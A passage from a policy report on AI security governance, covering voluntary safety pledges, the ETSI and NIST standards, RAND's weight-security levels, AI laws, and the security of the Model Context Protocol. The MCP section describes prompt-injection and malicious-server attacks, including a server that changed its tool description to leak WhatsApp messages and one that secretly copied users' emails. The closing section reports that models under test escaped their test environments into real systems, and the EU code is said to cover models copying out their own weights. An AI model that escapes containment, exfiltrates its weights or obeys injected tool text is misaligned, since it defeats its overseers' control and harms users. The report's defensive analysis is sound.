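Its finding about the stopping rule matters more for the Seoul commitments. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause alone, but later would only consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the panel thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

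The companies knew they had competitors when they signed in Seoul, and the text they signed made no exception for competition. Yet the usual defense for not stopping is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the world is no safer. That may be true, and it resembles the bootstrapping problem that slowed DNSSEC, in which nobody gains by going first.

### What public documents leave out

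None of these three studies tested a company's defenses, so a company with weak security would score well if its documents were good, and one with excellent security would score badly if its documents were short. Secrecy about security can also be reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. The White House commitments did not require companies to publish that information.

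This explains some of the low scores, but probably not all. A company can disclose that it has a program to detect insider threats without saying how the program works, as Anthropic did. Wang and colleagues found at least one company with public evidence for each of the three questions about weights.

The opposite error, in which a company publishes a promise and then breaks it, is harder to detect from documents alone. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded specific danger thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version in August 2025 omitted those thresholds. This case came to light because both versions were public. If a company failed to limit access to its weights, outsiders would probably learn of it only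 after a leak.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that AI companies hire outside reviewers to check whether the companies follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to do this. Reviewers with access to a company's offices and records could judge its security without publishing details that would help an attacker. They would still be judging the company only against standards it had written for itself.

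### First drafts of law, or substitutes for it

The case for voluntary texts rests largely on speed, and the dates support it.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem known | By 2013: published attacks on neural networks | By 2013 | 2019: committee set up to study AI rules |
| Text agreed | July 2023 | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| In force | Not applicable: voluntary | Not applicable: voluntary | Not yet: 1 of 5 ratifications |
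| Carried out | End of 2024: average score of 53% | May 2025: 12 of 20 frameworks published | Too early |
| Effect measured | None | None | Too early |

Twelve companies published frameworks within a year of the Seoul summit, but the convention adopted the same month as the summit still binds nobody. Nobody has shown that the promises made model weights harder to steal. Even a perfect score from Wang and colleagues would not show that signing had changed a company's behavior.

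Binding rules have also borrowed from voluntary texts. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators could require these frameworks partly because companies had already shown that they could write them.

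Critics reply that voluntary commitments let governments put off legislation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. When the White House announced its commitments, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023). The companies had agreed to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress passed no such law over the next two years. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had included binding reporting duties, but the voluntary commitments remained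 in place.

This history does not prove that the voluntary commitments took the place of a law, because Congress might have done nothing without them too. In Europe they clearly did not, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the five texts existed. The commitments seem to have helped where legislators were already willing to act. In Washington they were made in the absence of a law, and they may have made that absence easier to tolerate.

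Turning company frameworks into law also gives companies a legal reason to keep them vague, unless regulators set a minimum for what a framework must contain. A company can be fined for failing to provide specific protections it promised for its weights, but it is much harder to show that it broke a promise of "appropriate" security. It is also unclear what would count as a violation under the California law.

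## 2023 to 2026: security standards and laws for AI developers

Regulators who want more than a promise of "appropriate" security need a text that lists what developers must do. One such text went from a British consultation to a European standard in 19 months.

### From a British code to a European standard

On 15 May 2024 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft code on AI cybersecurity and asked for comments by 9 August. The draft built on guidelines that the British and US cybersecurity agencies had issued in November 2023. Of the 123 responses DSIT received, 80% supported its plan to publish a voluntary code first and then take it to a standards body. The UK government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025, with thirteen principles, one more than the draft.

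The standards body was the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three organizations the EU recognizes for writing European standards. ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification with the same number of principles on 23 April, less than three months after the code. ETSI's members can approve a specification themselves. A full European standard also goes to national standards bodies for comments and a vote, and those bodies must then adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard.

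ETSI had a draft of the full standard, EN 304 223, by September 2025. The public enquiry ended on 30 November, according to a Slovenian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), and ETSI released the final text in December. Estonia and Slovenia had already adopted the standard when ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January 2026.

The standard covers AI systems that people will actually use, and leaves out those that academics build only for research. Its main requirements follow the life of a system:

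- **Design:** Train staff about attacks on AI, assess threats such as poisoned training data, and give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems.
- **Development:** Keep an inventory of models and data, separate development from other work, and check components from suppliers. Record where public training data came from, publish a way to report flaws, and test for security before release.
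- **Deployment:** Tell users how the system will use their data.
- **Maintenance:** Supply security updates, test again after major changes, and log what the system does.
- **End of life:** Dispose of data and models securely.

The committee could move quickly because it started with a text that was already finished and was general. The British code, for example, asks developers to give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection and leaves them to decide what that means. Thirteen days after announcing the standard, ETSI (2026) announced a method for checking AI systems continuously, because retraining can make a single audit out of date.

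The ETSI standard remains voluntary. An Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation linked to it, so a company cannot use it as automatic proof of compliance with the AI Act. Unlike most ISO standards, it is free to download, which should help it spread. Its use is hard to count because anyone can apply it without telling anybody.

NIST, the US standards agency, started earlier and spread its work over more documents. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists security as one of several qualities of a trustworthy system. In January 2024, ten months after a first draft, NIST published a catalogue of attacks on machine learning and possible defenses, which it revised in March 2025. In December 2025, it issued a draft showing how to apply its general cybersecurity framework to AI. By then it had also begun adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security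 controls for federal systems, to AI.

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organization. An auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate mostly shows that the company has a process for handling risks. ISO and IEC's more specific guidance on threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, was still a draft in 2025.

### RAND's five security levels

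None of these documents specifies how hard it should be to steal a frontier model. The usual scale for that comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organization RAND (2024), which draws on interviews with about thirty experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and raiding a building, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop.

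| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Several people must approve sensitive access, staff use weights only through restricted software |
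| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defense |

The limits on outgoing data rely on models being much larger than their answers. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes, while most answers are short pieces of text. If hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave the room, an attacker who has beaten every other defense still needs about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

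The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen employees at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

RAND counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's LLaMA spread online in March 2023 after the company shared it with researchers, and a Mistral model leaked in January 2024. Neither leak required a state's resources. But RAND warned that most state operations stay secret, so counting known thefts would understate the danger.

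RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, adapts the five levels to the research ideas behind a model, which can be stolen even if the model's weights are well protected. A spy can learn some of these ideas from a short conversation or by looking at a screen, and a limit on outgoing data would not prevent this.

### What developers say they meet

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, explains that Anthropic's current protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that string together previously unknown flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer's protections covered those attackers.

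Google DeepMind set itself a lower target on RAND's scale in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary, the new standard for models that people could misuse is "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework set its own security standard for highly capable models instead of using RAND's scale.

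An outside estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, but this is hard to check because companies publish few details. The August report listed ten controls on Anthropic's weights, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people, but the public version redacted caveats about six of them.

Companies have also become more reluctant to promise a higher level alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate research or help experts create new biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks promising this level is worthwhile only if its competitors do too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept a lower level than the framework recommends if, for instance, its security at least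 matches that of similar models elsewhere.

This is partly reasonable, because a thief who fails at one company can try a less careful competitor, so one company's spending only partly protects the public. But if each company sets its security by what the others do, none of them may improve. Unlike with DNSSEC, a company that guards its weights protects its own most valuable property even if no other company does the same. That probably gives companies enough reason to pay for defenses against criminals and competitors. The extra spending needed to stop a state would benefit the public much more than the company, so law would matter most there.

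In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A nonprofit task force has since tried to work out the details. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. Their March 2026 draft adds new controls to NIST's SP 800-53. Weights would stay in small enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single building, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Some current AI chips also depend on the host computer's processor to keep their memory private, and chipmakers need years to change a design.

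The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If those dates hold, the models that most need SL5 would arrive at least a year before the buildings and chips it requires.

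### What the law requires

Several laws already bind AI developers.

| Law | Who it covers | Main security duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest models | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Test models, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
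| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers of AI for uses such as hiring, border control and medical devices | Resist attacks such as data poisoning and manipulated inputs | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher for large companies | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly makers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU | Secure default settings, security updates, reports of exploited flaws | €15 million or 2.5%, whichever is higher | Reports: September 2026; other main duties: December 2027 |
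| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion | Penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service | August 2023 |
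| China's amended Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Protect networks, respond to incidents | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | January 2026 |

The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the largest models. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives more detail. Companies that do not sign it must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

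Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. That is close to RAND's SL3. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, points out that the code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework and defines this as going beyond best practice. On paper, a signatory therefore cannot defend weak security by showing that its competitors' security is equally weak.

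The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little from stealing it. But as openly released models improve, companies can stop protecting closed models that were recently at the frontier.

California's lawmakers passed SB 53 less than a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. The law's wording on model weights goes back to the White House commitments of 2023. A large developer must describe how it secures "unreleased" weights against insiders and outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

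The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a theft by a foreign intelligence service that harms no one might never be reported to the state. The European code is stricter. It requires signatories to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and it expressly includes cases where a model copies out its own weights.

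The Cyber Resilience Act covers AI software that people install on their devices, including any remote processing the software needs to work, though it was not written mainly for AI. It mostly does not cover models that people use only through a website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's security requirements also counts as meeting those of the AI Act.

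### China's guidance and its binding rules

China's best-known document on AI security is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and not legally binding. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published it in September 2024, released a second version a year later, and has since issued version 3.0. The framework sorts risks into types and recommends measures against each, from data security to keeping people in control of advanced systems.

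China's binding measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, only four months after the first draft. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and much of the assessment concerns the content of a model's output. A TC260 standard on generative AI advises developers to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it when they assess services, so it has much of the effect of a rule.

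General cybersecurity law does more to protect the systems themselves. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum fines and added an article on AI, which mainly commits the state to support research and strengthen supervision. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a major security incident, and most other operators have had four. These deadlines are much shorter than California's, though a report made within an hour can contain little beyond the fact that an incident has occurred.

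### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research service, high-risk uses such as hiring had a two-year transition period, and AI inside products that already needed outside safety checks had three years. Companies were supposed to have technical standards well before those periods ended.

The Act sets goals, such as resistance to attack, and leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, a European body writes it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and from then on the law presumes that anyone who follows the standard complies.

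The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for them, including cybersecurity. The committees missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August. According to Longterm Wiki, the first draft to reach public enquiry did so on 30 October 2025 and dealt with quality management.

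The delay arose partly because the committees started work before legislators had settled the text. They also could not simply copy ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard lets an organization judge risks against its own objectives, while the Act is supposed to protect other people's health, safety and rights. National delegations then had to reach consensus on questions where there was little engineering practice to codify.

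In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act. In November the Commission proposed that the Act's high-risk duties start only once standards or similar guidance were ready, or by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The amendment came into force in July 2026, days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It delayed the duties by 16 months for high-risk uses and by a year for AI in regulated products.

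Supporters of the delay argued that a company cannot sensibly build to a standard that does not yet exist, because it might pay for one set of controls in 2026 and have to replace them when the standard is published. Smith cites the EU's Radio Equipment Directive as a precedent. Until harmonised cybersecurity standards became available in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products.

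That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the AI Act lets providers of most high-risk uses assess themselves even without a standard, with biometric systems the main exception. Without standards, most companies would have been unsure how much they had to do to comply, but they would not have had to hire an inspector. Regulators could also have reduced some of that uncertainty by being lenient in the first year with companies that had made a reasonable effort.

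A stronger objection from critics was that companies subject to the rules also send experts to the committees that write the standards, so these companies can now save money if the committees work slowly. The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless it is for public authorities or its maker later changes the design significantly. High-risk systems sold during the extra months may therefore stay outside the rules for as long as they are in use, which can be a long time.

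The case for waiting seems weak for cybersecurity. ETSI's standard was available seven months before the original deadline, and the Commission could have pointed companies to it as temporary guidance. The standard is too general to settle every question the Act raises, but it would have been a reasonable starting point. The delay did not affect the duties on the largest models, so it matters more to a hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool than to the security of frontier weights.

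### One timetable

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and ETSI | Nov: joint guidelines | May: draft code | Jan: code; Apr: specification; Dec: European standard | Jan: national adoption |
| NIST | Jan: risk framework | Jan: catalogue of attacks | Mar: revised catalogue; Dec: draft cybersecurity profile | Further drafts |
| ISO and IEC | Dec: ISO/IEC 42001 | n/a | ISO/IEC 27090 still in draft | n/a |
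| EU | May: Commission requests AI standards | Aug: AI Act in force; Dec: Cyber Resilience Act in force | Aug: duties for largest models | Aug 2026: fines for largest models; Dec 2027 and Aug 2028: high-risk duties |
| California | n/a | Sep: earlier bill vetoed | Sep: SB 53 signed | Jan 2026: SB 53 in effect |
| China | Aug: generative AI measures | Sep: TC260 framework | Sep: second version | Jan 2026: amended Cybersecurity Law |

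China's generative AI measures went from first public draft to binding duties in four months, and SB 53 took about a year. The Cyber Resilience Act will take more than five years, and the AI Act's high-risk rules will take more than six and a half, counting from the Commission's April 2021 proposal.

Less had to be settled before the faster laws could take effect. SB 53 mostly made large developers' existing frameworks binding. China's measures gave officials wide discretion, and the detailed standard came later. By contrast, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to thousands of companies in very different industries, and many of those companies had never tested an AI system against an attack. The rules also depend on standards that nobody had written when the law passed.

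## 2024 to 2026: protocols that connect AI agents to other systems

Software companies settled on a standard for AI agents in about a year, without a government mandate, while European committees were still writing standards for the AI Act. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a set of rules for exchanging data between AI applications and outside tools such as calendars, databases and payment services. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and tool. OpenAI began supporting the protocol in March 2025, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon also back it. Other protocols, such as Google's Agent2Agent, connect agents to one another, but MCP is the most widely used.

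### What happens when an agent calls a tool

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of software, called hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chatbot. It contains a separate client for each server it connects to. Servers offer tools to the agent and can run on the user's own computer or remotely.

The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, security guidance from May 2026, uses the example of an assistant that plans a trip, which might include searching for flights.

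| Step | What happens | What someone has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | The user adds a flight-search server to the host | The server's author, and anyone who can edit the host's settings |
| Describe | The server sends a list of its tools, each with a description in plain language | That the descriptions are honest, since the model relies on them |
| Choose | The model picks a tool and fills in details such as dates | That nothing the model has read has misled it |
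| Approve | The host asks the user for permission | That the host really asks and the user understands the question |
| Call | The client sends the request to the server | That the caller has a right to use the tool |
| Act | The server searches for flights or changes something in the user's account | That the server does only what the user approved |
| Return | The server sends back a result, which the model reads | That the model treats the result as information and not as a command |

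The Model Context Protocol's rules for message format are much stricter than its safeguards against untrustworthy tools. Its specification requires hosts to get explicit user consent before using any tool, and tells developers to distrust tool descriptions unless they come from a trusted server. However, it acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles.

The design keeps servers apart by giving each one only the information it needs and leaving the full conversation with the host. But the model may read text from all of them, so a malicious server can influence how the agent uses a legitimate one. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers got an agent to reveal WhatsApp messages this way. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and changed it after its second use. Approved servers can often change what they do without new approval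 from users.

Criminals can exploit the same trust. Bucknall and colleagues cite an unofficial server for the email service Postmark. The server built up trust over 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. Excessive permissions are another weakness. The NSA found that users of a server for GitHub, a site that stores software code, could give an agent access to all their private projects when it needed only one.

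### Servers that do not check the caller

The first version of MCP did not require servers to verify callers' identities. Its designers had mainly local tools in mind, but a remote server needs the same protection as any other online service. In March 2025 the maintainers added optional authorization rules based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password.

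Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live remote servers. About 41% let anyone use their tools, 29% relied on a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one, meant for internal use, exposed more than 5,000 customer records because its owner had left out authentication by mistake.

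They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of the flaws could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. The most common type affected 96.6% of the servers and involved dynamic client registration, which lets new clients sign themselves up automatically.

These results are bad, but the 119 servers tested were only 5% of the OAuth servers found. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that offered dynamic registration and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, so the sample probably underrepresents well-protected servers.

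### Faster than the internet

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 73,338 potential MCP servers in public collections by February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's launch. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers.

MCP has spread far faster than ARPANET did, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. Stein counted 19,388 verified servers after removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that did not qualify. Each of these is a published program that may have no users, whereas an internet host was a machine that somebody had connected. Even so, ARPANET had far fewer than 19,000 machines in its second year.

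Reported monthly downloads of MCP's official software toolkits also rose, from 97 million in December 2025 (Soria Parra, 2025, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*) to close to half a billion by July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same system can download a toolkit many times, so these figures do not count users.

Agents are also using MCP for riskier work. Stein estimated from downloads that tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of the protocol's use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The other tools only read or analyze data. Over roughly the same period, AI coding agents began helping to write most new servers, which probably makes it easier for people who know little about security to publish one.

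### The case for a security debt

Bucknall and colleagues compare MCP with the internet's protocols because both let different systems work together and become more useful as more people adopt them. A central group approves each specification, but nobody has to follow it. Their first conclusion is that if developers neglect security while an agent protocol is new, security problems accumulate and become harder to fix as adoption grows. A secure version then has to compete with an insecure one that existing systems already support, as happened with DNSSEC.

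The NSA wrote that MCP had spread faster than its security model developed and that, "much like early web protocols", it left too much for developers to decide.

Bucknall and colleagues give two early examples of the problem. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement dynamic client registration safely, so in November 2025 the maintainers chose a preferred replacement, in which a client points to a published document that describes the client. They kept the old method so existing software would still work. In July 2026 they formally deprecated it, meaning they advised against using it and planned to remove it later, but it still works.

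The other example concerns local servers, which MCP's official toolkits start by running a command from the client's settings without checking it. The security company OX Security disclosed this in April 2026. An attacker who could change the settings could run other programs. One proposed fix would have let clients start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on the settings being trustworthy, so the host's developer has to protect them. The fix would also have stopped existing local servers from starting until their authors published new files in the required format.

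Anthropic's position is defensible, since plenty of ordinary software runs commands from its settings. But it leaves many developers to solve the same problem separately, and some will do it badly. MCP's official server catalogue also lacks code scanning, which is planned for a later version.

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that MCP already has a security debt. The argument depends on evidence that flaws are becoming more expensive to fix, and the tests by Zhou and colleagues show only that flaws are common.

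Some of MCP's weaknesses, such as its exposure to prompt injection, also have no reliable fix yet, whereas HTTPS worked long before most websites used it. Authentication lets an agent verify which server sent a message, but the message may still be unsafe to read. Developers also update their models every few months, which could remove old weaknesses or add new ones.

### Who controls MCP

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) describes the foundation as a fund under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Bucknall and colleagues also conclude that a small number of people and companies still control the protocol, and they contrast this arrangement with the IETF.

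| | IETF | MCP and its foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Open to anyone, with no membership | Anyone can contribute to MCP, but companies pay for seats in the foundation |
| Technical decisions | Rough consensus in working groups, then approval by a steering group | Six core maintainers decide, under two lead maintainers with ultimate authority |
| Choosing leaders | Ten contributors, drawn at random, fill many senior posts | Lead maintainers serve for life; eight companies appoint all but one of the foundation's board |
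| Removing leaders | Twenty eligible participants can start a recall, which needs a three-quarters vote | The community has no way to do it |

The eight companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's charter does not allow a ninth company to join their tier. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter. All of MCP's maintainers in the top two ranks work for the eight companies, and only the two lead maintainers can propose changes to how the project is run.

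Other projects under the Linux Foundation share power more widely. Contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, elect its steering committee. At PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, a large majority of the core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer.

The IETF is also less open in practice than its rules suggest. Companies pay employees to take part, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32 to 42% of its draft documents between 2010 and 2019. Critics say its confrontational style drives some nonprofit groups away.

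Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favor their employers' products or reject a security measure that conflicted with their employers' interests, but do not accuse them of abusing their position. MCP's code is open, so unhappy developers could copy it and start a rival, but many of the companies that might support one already back MCP. Bucknall and colleagues also accept that concentrated control could help security, because a few leaders can impose a safer design quickly.

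### What happened to OSI

Formal standards bodies represent more countries than MCP's foundation does, but their networking standard, OSI, lost to TCP/IP. National delegations at ISO and the ITU's standards arm, now called ITU-T, spent several years negotiating complete specifications before anyone had working products. The IETF, which maintained TCP/IP, expected working software with each proposal and revised its specifications as people used them. Universities and researchers had already adopted TCP/IP, and the web's growth after 1993 made it practically impossible to replace.

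Arnaud Taddei, who chairs ITU-T Study Group 17, the ITU's expert group on security standards, says the work needed for agents is comparable in scope to OSI. In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, he also says that there is "absolutely no model" for securing agents across providers. He meant the OSI comparison to convey the size of the task, but OSI also failed to displace TCP/IP. MCP already has a similar lead, so an official protocol meant to replace it would probably fail too.

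One part of OSI, the X.509 format for websites' certificates, is still essential to internet security. Engineers could use it with TCP/IP and ignore the rest of OSI. Formal bodies may therefore do better by writing pieces that engineers can use with existing protocols, especially for identity, since credentials from one country or company are of little use if others do not recognize them.

### Identity, permissions, logs and suspension

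The ITU and NIST are both working on pieces of this kind. On 9 July 2026 the ITU launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, backed by 54 governments. According to The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026), the ITU uses such groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists. Anyone from an ITU member country can join for free. The chair works for Thales, a French technology company, and the vice-chair for Huawei. Digital Pakistan reported that the group planned to meet first in Paris in November 2026 and then in Geneva in January 2027.

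Study Group 17 had 25 projects on agents after its June meeting, 17 of them new. In a letter, ITU (2026) asked the IETF to compare this list with its own work and to cooperate on a common identity system for agents and people. Biometric Update reported that 29 of the 42 national delegations at the June meeting came from countries eligible for World Bank support. Most of those 29 countries have no company with a seat on the board of MCP's foundation.

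NIST's effort began in February with a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards, including OAuth, could work for agents, and it received more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo was still presenting the feedback and next steps at a conference in November, in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

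Agents need their own identities because they often act through a person's account, which makes it hard to tell who did what. An MCP request includes the client's name, but the client supplies it itself. A verifiable identity would also allow an agent to have narrower permissions than its user, such as permission to read a calendar but not delete entries. In May the NSA criticized MCP for having no standard way to exchange permissions based on a user's or agent's role.

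NIST's project would examine how to use logs to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the person who gave the agent authority. Many MCP systems currently keep no logs or record very little, according to the NSA.

The ITU's work also covers suspending an agent. Suspension is reliable only if every service the agent uses stops accepting its credentials. When the NSA reviewed MCP, the protocol relied on access tokens but didn't specify how to revoke them, so each developer had to decide how to do it.

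### How quickly a few companies can change a protocol

MCP's maintainers work much faster than these bodies. They locked the draft of a major new version on 21 May 2026 and published the final text about ten weeks later, on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Official toolkits in four programming languages supported it the same day. The new version removed the opening exchange of messages and the sessions that earlier connections used, so many developers had to change their software.

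The release also improved security. Clients must now check which authorization service has answered them, and a server may ask the user for information only while it is handling a request. Some of the NSA's criticism no longer applies because the release removed sessions, though an attacker could still misuse a stolen access token.

A new MCP specification reaches existing servers only when the thousands of people and companies that operate them install updates. The maintainers have promised to keep deprecated features working for at least a year. MCP may already be too widespread for a forced switch like ARPANET's in 1983.

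Its backers have an advantage that the IETF lacked, because they make many of the applications that connect to MCP servers, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. If those applications warned users about unverified servers, developers would have a strong reason to improve their servers, much as Chrome's warnings gave website owners a reason to adopt HTTPS. Blocking open servers might do little harm if most are tests and demonstrations, as the sample from Zhou and colleagues suggests. But a server that only reports the weather may not need authentication, so blocking every open server would cause some needless trouble.

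Bucknall and colleagues suggest free scanning tools, warnings built into the official toolkits, and certification requirements from large companies or government agencies. All of these depend on the maintainers first defining what a secure server has to do, which they have not done for many important features.

The companies also need a reason to act. Much of the July redesign made servers easier to run at large scale, which developers had requested and which helps companies that sell cloud services. Three months earlier, Anthropic had declined a security fix that would have broken existing local servers. The cases differ, because Anthropic did not accept that the protocol was at fault in the earlier one. But the July release shows that the maintainers will break existing software when they think the benefit is large enough, so compatibility alone is a weak reason to postpone a security fix.

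## 2026: AI systems that can break into networks, and how companies and governments responded

Unfixed flaws became much easier to exploit in 2026. In April an AI model became the first to take over a small simulated company network without human help. By December two newer models had taken over a much better defended one. In the months between, models that developers were testing escaped their test environments and got into real systems.

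### From a weak network to a hardened one

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attacker has to link many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and weak defenses. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

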